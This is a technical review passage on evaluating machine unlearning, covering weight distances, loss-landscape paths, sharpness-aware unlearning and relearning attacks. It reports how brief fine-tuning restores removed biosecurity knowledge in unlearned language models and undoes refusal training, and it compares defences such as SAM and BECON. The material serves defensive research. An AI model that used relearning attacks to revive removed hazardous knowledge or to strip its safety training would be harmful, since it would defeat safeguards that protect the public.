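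### Layer-wise distance in a 2026 toolkit

*SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit for testing unlearning on image classifiers, uses the same distance under another name. Its "layer-wise distance" to the retrained model adds up the squared differences within each layer, adds the layers together and takes the square root. This is the Euclidean distance over all the weights, so it doesn't show which layers differ.

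They tested the toolkit on 17,534 photographs of 105 celebrities. In one experiment, each method had to make a ResNet-18 forget one person. The results are averages over five people and ten random seeds. The retrained model never identified the forgotten person in new photographs.

| Method | Distance to retrained model | Accuracy on the forgotten person |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 31.52 | 29.2% |
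| Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) | 31.55 | 2.0% |
| Loss-free SSD | 31.56 | 0.0% |
| Bad Teacher | 31.72 | 0.3% |
| Random labels | 31.98 | 0.0% |
| UNSIR | 32.25 | 89.4% |

The two SSD methods select weights by their importance to the forget set. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate other models, and UNSIR impairs the model and then repairs it. The model closest to the retrained one still recognised the forgotten person in 29% of photographs. UNSIR left recognition almost intact, yet its distance from the retrained model was only 2% larger than the smallest. Andreou and colleagues do not report the distance between two retrained models, so we cannot tell whether a distance of 31.5 is large or small.

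*Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark of 18 unlearning methods for image classifiers, found a similar pattern when it tested deleting a random tenth of the training data. None of its unlearned ResNet-18 models came close to the retrained weights, and models at similar distances from those weights performed very differently.

### Comparing retrained models with one another

*Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison. In federated learning, participants called clients train a shared model by sending updates to a server without sharing their data. Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, then removed one client and retrained three models on the data of the other nine.

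The first retrained model was 141.757 from the original model and 141.913 from the second retrained model. The original had trained on the removed client's data and had undergone no unlearning, yet it was about 0.1% closer to the first retrained model than another correctly retrained model was. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two sets of weights and ignores their lengths, was close to zero between retrained models. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was about 0.1055 for both comparisons.

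The models were much easier to tell apart by their behaviour. On the removed client's data, the original model scored 99.4% and the three retrained models scored between 79.1% and 80.5%. Their accuracies on ordinary test images were also within 1.4 points of each other. Wei and colleagues conclude that parameter distances are not an effective way to evaluate unlearning.

The experiment was small, with four models and one dataset, and it did not measure the distance to any approximately unlearned model. But it still shows that a large distance from one retrained model is not evidence of failed unlearning, since a second retrained model would also be far from the first.

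### Why the distances are nearly equal

A different random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the data, so training can end in a different low-loss region. For this reason, *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a 2023 competition, compares distributions of models rather than single models, as certified unlearning does.

Repeating only the unlearning step doesn't capture this variation. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) points out that SSD is deterministic, so ten runs from one trained model all produce the same unlearned model. The paper's image experiments used 75 training seeds.

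The neurons within a hidden layer are also interchangeable. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the other with weights of 3 and 4. Swapping them changes the list of weights from (1, 2, 3, 4) to (3, 4, 1, 2). The output stays the same for every input, but the distance between the two lists is 4. A layer with hundreds of neurons has an enormous number of possible orderings, and nothing in training favours one over another. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) gives this as a reason to compare the models' output probabilities instead of their weights.

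Geometry explains why the distances are so similar as well as large. If two models start at the same point and each moves a distance of 10, with an angle θ between their directions, the distance between them at the end is

√(10² + 10² − 2 × 10 × 10 × cos θ)

In a space with millions of dimensions, two independent random directions are almost exactly at right angles, so their cosine is about zero. Models that move in such directions end up 14.1 apart, further from each other than from where they started.

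Trained networks behave in much the same way. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) compared two ResNet-18 models trained independently on CIFAR-10 and found cosine similarities below 0.04 in every layer listed. They also found that models trained with the same settings but different seeds have similar weight variances in each layer. Since the average weight is close to zero, their weight vectors also have similar lengths.

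Two vectors at right angles, each of length 100, are 141.4 apart, which is close to the distances that Wei and colleagues measured. In such cases, the distance mostly reflects the lengths of the weight vectors, which depend largely on the training settings. This also makes it hard to compare unlearning methods that use different amounts of weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights during training, and *Deep Unlearn* reports this difficulty.

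An unlearning method has little effect on a distance this large. If the original model is 141.8 from the retrained one and unlearning moves it by 10 at right angles to the line between them, the new distance is √(141.8² + 10²), or about 142.2. The distance would be the same whether the update removed all trace of the forget set or none of it.

### When the distance is informative

Interpreting the distance from an unlearned model to a retrained one requires two reference values: the distance from the original model to a retrained one, and the distance between retrained models. If these are almost equal, a similar distance for the unlearned model does not show whether it forgot. The measure is more useful when retraining produces nearly the same weights each time.

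Convex models are the clearest case. With a penalty on large weights, training logistic regression to convergence gives the same weights from any seed. If L is the loss on the retain set and μ is a lower limit on its curvature, then

‖u − r‖₂ ≤ ‖∇L(u)‖₂ / μ

The developer can therefore limit the distance to the retrained model by computing one gradient, without retraining. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) defends distance measures partly by citing similar work by Mavrothalassitis and colleagues (2025), who define unlearning error in logistic regression as a difference in weights and connect it to membership inference.

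For deep networks, experimenters can fix the starting weights and the order of the data, as Thudi and colleagues did. This can make the trained weights much more similar. Tian and colleagues trained VGG16, another image network, twice with the same seed, so that only some random alterations to the training images differed. The cosine similarity between the two models' layers ranged from 0.45 to 0.98, compared with at most 0.08 when the seeds differed. Using the same seed may not be enough for unlearning, because removing examples can change the contents of every later batch. Andreou and colleagues used one seed for both the original and the retrained model, and the distances they measured for ResNet-18 still barely differed between methods.

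Short fine-tuning from a common base model, as in TOFU and MUSE, also keeps models close together. Cosine similarity between their full weight vectors is therefore a poor way to compare them. If the base model's weight vector has length 100 and two fine-tuning runs each move it by 1 in independent directions, the resulting models have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, whatever each has learned. Comparing the two changes from the base reveals more. The order of training can still matter, and Yu and colleagues found that its effect on unlearning persisted when they varied the learning rate.

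In Andreou and colleagues' second network, a vision transformer that they fine-tuned from a public pretrained model, distance from the retrained model was a reasonable sign of general damage but a poor guide to forgetting. The three unlearned models furthest from the retrained one, at distances of 63, 87 and 105, were on average 2.4, 3.9 and 22.7 points less accurate than it on the remaining people. The three nearest were all within one point of its accuracy. But the nearest, from Bad Teacher at 34.0, still recognised the forgotten person 17.9% of the time, while random labels, at 36.9, reduced recognition to zero.

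### Distance from the original model

Some papers instead measure how far unlearning moved the model from its original weights. This requires no retrained model, but it doesn't show whether the weights moved in the right direction. In *Deep Unlearn*, most unlearned ResNet-18 models were closer to the original than to the retrained model. This is expected of short runs that start from the original, and it doesn't by itself show that the models failed to forget. Researchers have also used distance from the original to predict resistance to relearning, but *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a random or destructive update can move the weights just as far while ruining the model.

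## Paths and flatness in the loss landscape

Every point on the line between two models' weights is itself a model that researchers can test. If these models work about as well as the two at the ends, they all belong to the same low-loss region, or basin, however far apart the ends are. If performance collapses partway, a barrier separates the two ends. Researchers have used such paths to compare unlearned models with retrained ones. They have also studied how flat the loss is around a single unlearned model, since a model in a flat region may be slower to relearn what it has forgotten.

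### Straight and curved paths

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two models. The straight path between them is

φ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂

where t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0.5, every weight is the average of its values in the two models. If performance does not worsen sharply anywhere on this line, the models have linear mode connectivity.

A curved path needs a third set of weights, θ₁₂, which bends the line to one side:

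φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

The experimenter finds a good θ₁₂ by training it. At each step, they pick a random t, build the model at that point on the curve, compute its loss and adjust only θ₁₂ to reduce the loss. Garipov and colleagues showed in 2018 that curves like this can connect networks trained from different random starting weights, with low loss along the whole curve.

A straight path is a harder test, and two models can fail it for reasons unrelated to what they learned. With weights (1, 2, 3, 4), the two-neuron network from the discussion of weight distances multiplies a positive input by 1 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 14. Swapping the neurons gives (3, 4, 1, 2) and the same output. Halfway between the two, the weights are (2, 3, 2, 3), and the network multiplies the input by 12 instead of 14.

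### Two conditions for unlearned models

In ordinary mode connectivity, the path only has to keep one loss low. An unlearned model has to do well on the retain set and badly on the forget set, so Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, set two conditions. For every t between 0 and 1,

L(retain set; φ(t)) ≤ (1 − t) · L(retain set; θ₁) + t · L(retain set; θ₂)

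L(forget set; φ(t)) ≥ (1 − t) · L(forget set; θ₁) + t · L(forget set; θ₂)

L is the usual prediction loss. A barrier is a rise in loss on the retain set or a fall in loss on the forget set. A fall means that some model partway along the path fits the forget set better than it should. The forget-set condition sets no upper limit on loss and doesn't involve a retrained model, so a path can satisfy it even if its models do far worse on the forget set than a retrained model would.

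To measure barriers, Cheng and Amiri follow a benchmark score f along the path. For a score where lower is better, such as word-for-word recall of the forget set, the maximum and mean barriers are

B_max = max over t of f(t) − max{f(0), f(1)}

B_mean = ∫₀¹ max(f(t) − max{f(0), f(1)}, 0) dt

If recall is 20 at one end, 24 at the other and 30 at its peak, the maximum barrier is 6. These formulas are more lenient than the two conditions because they count only the amount above the worse endpoint. A score that rises from 20 to 24 has no barrier, even if the whole rise happens in one jump.

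### Unlearned models from different seeds

Cheng and Amiri tested gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU on TOFU, MUSE and the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They also tested gradient ascent, random labelling, Bad Teacher and saliency unlearning on three classification tasks: CIFAR-10 photographs, drug interactions described in biomedical text, and sentences paired with images. Saliency unlearning applies random labelling only to the weights that matter most for the forget set. They evaluated 16 evenly spaced models along each path. Both endpoints came from the same original model, which makes a smooth path more likely than it would be between networks that started from different random weights.

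When the endpoints differed only in their random seeds, most paths were smooth. On MUSE, NPO and SimNPO kept recall of the forget set low and knowledge of the retain set high along the whole curve. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU also sometimes produced smooth paths, but these connected two poorly unlearned models. Paths for random labelling were less regular. Forget quality dipped by about 0.1 midway when the task was to forget two TOFU authors, and rose midway when it was to forget 20.

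On the classification tasks, a smooth straight path connected Bad Teacher's endpoints, but training failed to find a good curve between them. A good curve did exist, because a straight line is a quadratic curve with θ₁₂ at the midpoint. Failing to find a curve is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

Using different training styles for two unlearning runs raised the barrier between them more than using different seeds did. The average maximum barrier on forget-set measures was 3.0 for ordinary runs with different seeds. It was 2.2 when both runs used curriculum learning, which presents the examples in a planned order, and 1.2 when both used a second-order optimiser, which takes account of curvature. It rose to 8.8 when only one run used curriculum learning, and to 8.1 when only one used the second-order optimiser. Cheng and Amiri infer that unlearning with the same loss can reach a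 different basin if the training style changes.

Barriers also shrank as the model and the forget set grew. The table gives the maximum barrier, with the mean barrier in brackets, for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights.

| Share of data to forget | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1 (4.1) | 9.6 (3.0) | 7.5 (2.8) |
| 5% | 8.2 (0.9) | 5.9 (0.8) | 3.0 (0.8) |
| 10% | 2.9 (0.3) | 1.7 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.0) |

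Cheng and Amiri add that the smoother paths for large models came with worse unlearning, so the two models with a barrier of zero between them in the last row may both have failed to unlearn. There is also no agreed height at which a barrier separates two basins. Cheng and Amiri treat 8.8 as a sign of separate basins, and the 18.1 in the first row is about twice that. The figures are also averages over several forget-set measures, which may not share a scale.

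Cheng and Amiri suggest using barriers to predict how hard a forget set is to unlearn. The maximum barrier was 10.3 for a forget set that earlier work had classed as easy and 18.5 for one classed as hard. It was 18.1 for the default set, so the measure distinguishes the easy set from the default more clearly than it distinguishes the hard set.

### Models in one basin can behave differently

A path can be smooth on one measure but not on another. Along a curve between two RMU models on the MUSE news articles, recall of the forget set and knowledge of the retain set hardly changed, but the benchmark's privacy score, where 0 is a match with the retrained model, ranged from −100 to +100. Models with nearly the same recall therefore differed from the retrained model in opposite directions. On the biomedical task, Bad Teacher's accuracy on the forget set stayed level along the path while its accuracy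 on the retain and test sets varied widely.

Shi and Wang (2025) use this variation in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*. They train a curve from the original model to an unlearned one, minimizing the retain-set loss minus a multiple of the forget-set loss, and then look for the best model on the curve. They choose it by comparing accuracy with two targets that don't require a retrained model. The target for the retain set is the original model's training accuracy. The target for a randomly chosen forget set is the original model's accuracy on fresh validation images.

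They tested this by deleting a random tenth of CIFAR-10. A version of gradient difference produced the unlearned model at the end of the curve, which differed from the retrained model by an average of 2.97 points over three accuracy measures and a membership inference score. The model they chose on the curve differed by 1.00. Over seven unlearning methods, the average gap fell by 49%. The best model was always in the last quarter of the curve, near the unlearned end. Choosing the best saved checkpoint from the ordinary unlearning run did not close the gap, so the gain didn't come only from having more models to choose from. All of these tests compare outputs, and a model near the original could match the retrained model's outputs while still holding forgotten information in its weights.

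### From the original model to the unlearned one

Cheng and Amiri also examined models along the straight line from the original model to each unlearned one. For much of the way, the models still behaved like the original, and then forgetting happened over a short stretch. On MUSE, word-for-word recall fell before the ability to answer questions about the articles or books did. On TOFU, word overlap with the correct answers fell before the statistical forget-quality score improved. They describe this as a model first suppressing text and only later unlearning it.

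A simpler explanation for the order is that reproducing a long passage requires many correct words in a row, so a small, uniform loss of accuracy damages it first. If each word is right with probability 0.99, a model gets 50 in a row right 61% of the time. At 0.95, it does so 8% of the time, but still gets a three-word answer right 86% of the time. Recall of passages would therefore fall before knowledge even if unlearning weakened everything at the same rate. Training also did not follow the straight line, so the model may have forgotten in a different order from the one seen along it. Siddiqui and colleagues have used connectivity with the original model to predict relearning in image classifiers.

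### No straight path to the retrained model

The most direct comparison with retraining evaluates models along the straight line between the weights of an unlearned model and a retrained one. Cheng and Amiri found that the forgetting measures did not change smoothly along this line for any method except NPO, even when general usefulness was steady and similar at both ends. They conclude that most approximate unlearning works through different mechanisms from retraining, citing work by Lubana and colleagues (2023) that connects linear mode connectivity with shared mechanisms.

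The inference needs a control that Cheng and Amiri do not report, a test of the path between two models retrained with different seeds. If those models also failed to connect, the failure would be a property of the straight-line test and would not be evidence about unlearning. The swapped-neuron example shows that this can happen even when two networks compute the same function in the same way.

Swapped neurons are less likely to explain a barrier on TOFU and MUSE, though, because all the models share a pretrained base and each neuron probably keeps its place. A barrier between two of these models is therefore more informative than one between networks trained from scratch. A smooth path is less informative, since it may connect two models near a common base regardless of what they have learned or forgotten since.

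The original model would be a useful second control, because it could pass the barrier test without having forgotten anything. If recall of the forget set falls steadily along the line from the original model to the retrained one, it never rises above its value at the original, which is the worse endpoint, so the barrier is zero.

A p-value can also make a small change look like a barrier. TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which depends on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, here of truth ratios. With 20 authors to forget there are 400 questions, and the standard large-sample formula gives these values:

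| Largest gap between the distributions | Forget quality |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.15 | 0.0002 |

If the gap is 0.05 at the unlearned end of a path and 0.10 in the middle, forget quality drops from 0.70 to 0.04, below the usual 0.05 threshold, and a plot shows a deep barrier even though the underlying change is small. With only two authors and 40 questions, the same gap of 0.10 gives a forget quality of about 0.99. If the unlearned model fails the test outright, its score is near 0 while the retrained model's is 1, so the score must fall somewhere on the line between them, probably abruptly. That drop shows only that the two models' outputs differ. Cheng and Amiri also used word overlap, which doesn't have this problem, but they only plot the comparison with retraining and don't give numerical barrier values.

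Their comparisons between unlearning methods give another reason for doubt. On the Harry Potter books, gradient ascent connected smoothly to every other method on measures of forgetting, which they take to mean that all the methods handle the forget set similarly. But NPO and SimNPO, which are closely related, did not connect smoothly to each other on those measures. If a smooth path meant a shared mechanism, NPO and SimNPO would each share one with gradient ascent but not with each other. A likelier explanation is that gradient ascent often wrecks a model, and mixing a wrecked model's weights into another model is unlikely to bring back a passage from a book.

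Cheng and Amiri have therefore shown that most unlearned models differ from the retrained one along a straight line in weight space, but not that they use different mechanisms. NPO's smooth path is not evidence of deletion, because relearning easily reverses NPO on other benchmarks.

### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used NPO to unlearn the biosecurity part of WMDP in the language model Zephyr. Accuracy fell to 26%, close to chance, but one pass of fine-tuning on 60 samples from the forget set brought it back to 63%.

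Their remedy adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, a training technique that looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. SAM was designed to help models perform better on new data. Fan and colleagues use it to make forgetting hold at nearby weights as well, since a relearning attack starts by moving the weights a short distance. Let F be the loss that an unlearning method minimises on the forget set, such as NPO's, and R the loss on the retain set. F is low when the model has forgotten, unlike the prediction loss on the same text. The objective is

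min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ of F(θ + δ) ] + λR(θ)

The inner maximum stands for an attacker who may change the weights by any δ of length up to ρ and picks the change that undoes the most forgetting. The outer minimum stands for the developer, who looks for weights at which even that change does little. Solving the inner problem exactly would take too long, so each training step approximates it:

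1. Compute the gradient of F at the current weights.
2. Move a distance ρ along that gradient, which is the direction that undoes forgetting fastest.
3. Compute the gradient of F again at this shifted point.
4. Return to the weights from before the shift and update them with the second gradient, together with the retain-set gradient.

For a small ρ, the inner maximum is approximately

F(θ) + ρ‖∇F(θ)‖₂

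so SAM penalises steep slopes in F as well as high values of F. Reducing the length of the gradient involves the second derivatives, or curvature, and this is how Fan and colleagues connect the method to flatness.

They compare SAM with four other ways of smoothing the loss. Randomised smoothing averages F over random changes to the weights. A gradient penalty adds the second term above to F directly. Curvature regularisation penalises how much the gradient changes over a small step. Weight averaging averages the weights of models saved during the last part of the run. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions before and after relearning, and lower accuracy is better.

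| Method | Before | 20 samples, 1 pass | 60 samples, 1 pass | 20 samples, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO with randomised smoothing | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO with curvature regularisation | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% |
| NPO with gradient penalty | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% |
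| Gradient difference | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 28% | 35% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

SAM helped every method resist relearning, with little or no loss of general knowledge. On the MMLU test, NPO's score fell from 44% to 42%, gradient difference's rose from 43% to 46%, and RMU's stayed at 57%. The gain in resistance was large when the attacker used 20 samples and much smaller with 60. RMU gained least. Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's weakness to the fact that it updates only three of the model's 32 layers, while an attacker can change all of them.

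SAM helped less on MUSE. Before the relearning attack, word-for-word recall was zero for both the news articles and the Harry Potter books, with or without SAM. Afterwards, recall of the news articles was 56.6 with NPO alone and 51.5 with SAM added, compared with 58.3 in the original model, so most of the news text came back either way. For the Harry Potter books, the figures were 67.5 and 58.4. Fan and colleagues did not run the same attack on MUSE's retrained model, so it is unclear how much of the recovered text the fine-tuning had taught again.

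The size of ρ also affects the results. On the books, a ρ of 0.001 left word-for-word recall after the attack at 70.9, slightly worse than plain NPO. A ρ of 0.1 lowered it to 53.0 but cut retained knowledge from 34.7 to 23.9. Fan and colleagues chose 0.01. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) has since applied SAM to erasing hallucinations from models that handle both images and text.

### Averaging models along a path

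Cheng and Amiri also used their paths as a defence. They took three evenly spaced models from the path between two unlearned models, added the two endpoints and averaged the weights of all five. On a straight path, this is the same as averaging the two unlearned models, but on a curve the trained weights θ₁₂ also contribute.

On WMDP, the averaged model scored 21.5% on the forget-set questions, compared with 24.1% for NPO alone. Cheng and Amiri count the lower score as better unlearning, but a model with none of the relevant knowledge should score about 25% by guessing. Both scores are already below that, so the difference doesn't show that averaging removed more knowledge.

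Cheng and Amiri also fine-tuned both models on general Wikipedia text that was not selected for cybersecurity content. Forgetting wore off quickly in the plain NPO model but lasted much better in the averaged one. They attribute this to a smoother loss around the averaged weights and cite Fan and colleagues' results in support, but they did not measure smoothness in the two models they attacked. When Fan and colleagues tested weight averaging, it helped clearly against an attack with 20 samples (31% with averaging, 43% without) but very little against one with 60 (60% with averaging, 63% without).

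### Does flatness explain the gain?

As evidence for flatness, Fan and colleagues plot the prediction loss on the forget set as a surface while moving the weights by varying amounts along two random directions. The surface has a sharp peak around plain NPO and is much flatter with each of the smoothing methods. On the retain set, the surfaces barely differ. They also found that RMU became smoother and more robust when SAM perturbed seven layers instead of three. So flatness and robustness occur together in these experiments.

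The loss surface can look flat in a plot along random directions and still be steep in the direction an attacker moves. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random direction of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/84,000 along any particular direction, including the one in which the attack starts. Fan and colleagues give no numerical measure of sharpness, such as the Fisher information that Xu and colleagues computed for language models.

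With NPO, the loss that SAM flattens is different from the one an attacker usually minimises. An attacker who fine-tunes on the forget set minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that text. NPO's gradient is the attacker's gradient reversed and multiplied by the weight w in NPO's formula, which shrinks as p falls below the original model's probability q. With β = 0.05, if p has fallen to e⁻¹⁰⁰ times q, which is plausible for a long passage, w is about 0.013. NPO's loss is then nearly flat, while the attacker's is about 75 times steeper.

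This suggests another way SAM could work. At the shifted point in its third step, the model has partly relearned the text, so p is higher. If p is back to e⁻⁴⁰ times q there, w rises to about 0.24, and the unlearning update is many times stronger than plain NPO's. SAM may therefore keep lowering p after NPO has almost stopped, and an attacker would then need more steps to restore p even if the landscape were no flatter. Multiple-choice accuracy can't show this difference, because both models already score near chance. One result from Fan and colleagues fits this explanation. When they attacked the models with adversarial prompts, the first few words from the NPO model had nearly the same probabilities as in the original model, whereas the smoothed models differed from the original from the first word.

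In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) attribute slow relearning to two properties of the attacker's loss: a small gradient near the released weights (a plateau) and a large condition number, which is the ratio of the greatest curvature to the smallest. When the condition number is large, a learning rate low enough to be stable in high-curvature directions makes little progress in low-curvature ones. Their proof assumes that curvature stays between two positive limits everywhere, which isn't true of deep networks.

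Their method, BECON, adds both properties to the training loss. On Zephyr's biosecurity questions, fine-tuning on 60 samples raised accuracy to 63% after plain NPO but only to 36% after NPO with BECON. Part of BECON increases the largest curvature, whereas a general preference for flatness would mean reducing it. In a related experiment, they trained a model to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on data that was one-fifth harmful. It gave harmful answers 23.9% of the time without a defence, 20.1% with the condition-number part alone, 10.4% with the plateau part alone and 3.7% with both. Most of the reduction came from the plateau part, which keeps the gradient small. SAM also penalises the gradient, which may be what the two methods have in common.

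A small gradient delays an attack but doesn't necessarily stop it. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that flattening the loss landscape is unlikely to give lasting protection, because lower curvature lets an attacker use a higher learning rate without making training unstable. They allow that reducing curvature more selectively might give some resistance.

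In the earlier two-weight network, which multiplies its input by ab, the flat region protects the copy with b = 0.1 only from an attacker who uses a small learning rate. A training step at a learning rate of 0.01 barely moves the output towards its target of 1. At a learning rate of 100, the same step takes a to 10 and the output to exactly 1.

Rosati and colleagues relearned the WMDP biosecurity questions in models unlearned with NPO, with and without SAM, at several learning rates. The table gives the average number of training steps and the final accuracy.

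| Learning rate | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 510 steps, 50.6% | 510 steps, 45.6% |
| 0.000005 | 66 steps, 61.3% | 73 steps, 60.5% |
| 0.000008 | 46 steps, 61.2% | 46 steps, 61.7% |
| 0.00001 | 40 steps, 61.6% | 43 steps, 62.6% |
| 0.00003 | 46 steps, 63.1% | 63 steps, 65.1% |

SAM kept accuracy five points lower at the lowest rate. At the next three rates the two models relearned almost equally fast, and at the highest rate the difference was within the variation between runs. This is the strongest evidence against a large, general benefit from SAM. The advantage that Fan and colleagues reported may depend on attacks that use few samples and stop early. BECON also protects less at a higher learning rate. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests with purely harmful data, the share of harmful answers was 1% at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 48% at 0.0001. They accept that the method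 slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it.

In image classifiers, deliberately making the forget-set loss sharper can improve unlearning. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) proves for a small two-layer network that SAM, which normally keeps a model from memorising noise, loses this property on the forget set when combined with gradient ascent. In experiments with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, SAM gave a better overall balance than ordinary gradient descent, mainly by preserving accuracy on the retain and test sets, although gradient descent often left lower accuracy on the forget set.

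Tang and Khanna then divided the weights into two groups, using SAM on the retain set for one and maximising sharpness on the forget set for the other. On ImageNet, this method had a combined score of 87.9, compared with 83.8 for a version of gradient difference and 84.8 for that version with a variant of SAM. Forget-set accuracy below the retrained model's raises this score, so a higher score doesn't always mean a closer match. But they report that the divided model also resisted relearning, which they attribute to separating the weights for the retain and forget sets. If a model made deliberately sharp on the forget set can resist relearning, flatness on that set can't be necessary for robustness.

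*Which weights change.* *Distance Is Not Enough* makes a similar case for language models. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of that weight's input. Fine-tuning on retain-set text therefore hardly moves weights whose inputs are active on forget-set text but inactive on retain-set text, so unlearning changes to those weights survive. The paper scores each unlearned model by how much its changes fall on such weights. Across 30 models on TOFU, the rank correlation between this score and the amount of forgotten text that relearning brought back was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance from the original model. Excluding models made with the paper's own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. The argument is weaker when the attacker has forget-set text, which activates those inputs again, although the correlations come from attacks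 that included such text. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) considers directions instead of individual weights, and argues that changes along the dominant directions of a model's internal representations are the easiest for an attacker to undo.

*Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) found that cruder optimisers, which round gradients or estimate them from loss values alone, can make unlearning more robust without changing the unlearning loss. Estimating gradients from random changes to the weights is similar to randomised smoothing, so part of this result may have the same cause as Fan and colleagues' result.

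SAM makes unlearned models harder to relearn under light attacks, but these experiments don't establish that flatness is the reason. A small gradient at the released weights is a better-supported explanation, and stronger suppression of the forget-set text is a plausible one that nobody has ruled out. An experiment to separate these explanations would have to compare models that give the forget-set text the same probability, measure the slope in the direction the attack takes, and let the attacker choose the learning rate.

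Resistance of this kind is also a different goal from matching a retrained model. A model that had never trained on the Harry Potter books would presumably learn them at a normal rate when fine-tuned on them. If an unlearned model learns them unusually slowly, anyone with the weights could detect that it differs from the retrained one. Developers would welcome this difference when removing dangerous knowledge, but it could be a problem for privacy, because an unusually flat loss around one person's data might reveal that the developer had removed it.

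## Relearning experiments with a retrained control

When fine-tuning revives knowledge in an unlearned model, part of the gain may be new learning. Few of the language-model experiments described so far measured that part, because doing so requires fine-tuning a retrained model in the same way. Retraining a small model takes hours at most, so researchers can fine-tune both the unlearned model and a retrained one.

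### Fine-tuning on the retain set alone

Siddiqui and colleagues used ResNet-18 (about 11 million weights) and repeated the main test on ResNet-34 (about 21 million). On CIFAR-10, they removed 500 photographs at a time, either from the airplane class or across all ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 photographs per class, they removed a tenth of the apple photographs. Each unlearning method ran for 100 epochs. The relearning attack was ten epochs of fine-tuning at a low learning rate on the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten photographs.

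The original and retrained models differ in accuracy only on unusual photographs, so whether this test can detect anything depends on which photographs are forgotten. Siddiqui and colleagues sorted the photographs by published scores of how consistently models classify each one, and made three forget sets: the most typical airplanes, the least typical, and a random selection.

With typical airplanes, the retrained model was already almost perfect on the forget set before any relearning. Its accuracy and an unlearned model's could hardly rise, so the attack could not show whether any knowledge of the forget set had survived unlearning. The random selection gave nearly the same result. On atypical airplanes, the retrained model got fewer than half right, so relearning could raise accuracy substantially.

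Several methods brought accuracy on the atypical airplanes down to around 50%, close to the retrained model's. They included SCRUB, random labelling and Circuit Breakers, which pushes a model's internal activations on the forget set away from the original model's. When Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned these models on the retain set alone, accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100%. The retrained model's accuracy hardly changed after the same fine-tuning.

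Adding 10 or 100 forgotten airplane photographs to the fine-tuning data slightly raised the retrained model's accuracy on the held-back ones, since a model can learn something about one atypical airplane from another. When the 500 atypical photographs came from all ten classes, the retrained model's accuracy on the held-back ones stayed very low even with 100 relearning examples, while many unlearned models again reached nearly 100%. New learning therefore explains almost none of the unlearned models' recovery in that version of the test.

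Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment only once, citing the size of the differences. That is reasonable for a jump from 50% to 100%, but less so for ranking methods that performed similarly. The result was weaker on Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs. Fine-tuning on the retain set raised SCRUB's accuracy on the forget set from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the retrained model's fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. SCRUB was already 18 points above the retrained model before fine-tuning, so incomplete unlearning accounts for much of the final gap.

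### Why retained photographs revive forgotten ones

Fine-tuning on retained photographs restores accuracy on the forget set partly because the model has seen those photographs before. When Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned a SCRUB model on test photographs instead, accuracy on the forget set recovered somewhat less. The difference shrank as they added forgotten photographs to the fine-tuning data.

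*Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (Xiao, Ye et al., 2025) proposes an explanation called pseudo-convergence. Training puts the original model in a region of weights where loss is low on both the retain and forget sets. Unlearning individual examples moves the model a short way out of this region, which is enough to lower its accuracy on the forget set to the level of unseen data. Its outputs then resemble a retrained model's, but it has not finished converging on the retain set. Further training on the retain set moves it back towards the original region, where loss on the forgotten examples is also low. A retrained model was never in that region, so the same training does not have this effect on it.

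Unlearning for longer doesn't necessarily fix this. Xiao and colleagues argue that a loss that combines forgetting and retention often keeps the model from converging. This may be why 100 epochs of unlearning did not protect the models that Siddiqui and colleagues tested.

Xiao and colleagues use this effect in a privacy attack. They fine-tune the unlearned model on retained data at a reduced learning rate, then run membership inference on the examples in question. For individual examples, the attack was up to 1.12 times as accurate as earlier attacks. Their defence first makes the model's activations on the forget set orthogonal to what they were before, then trains on the retain set alone until the model converges. They report that this brought their attack close to random guessing while using 2–12% of the computation that retraining needs.

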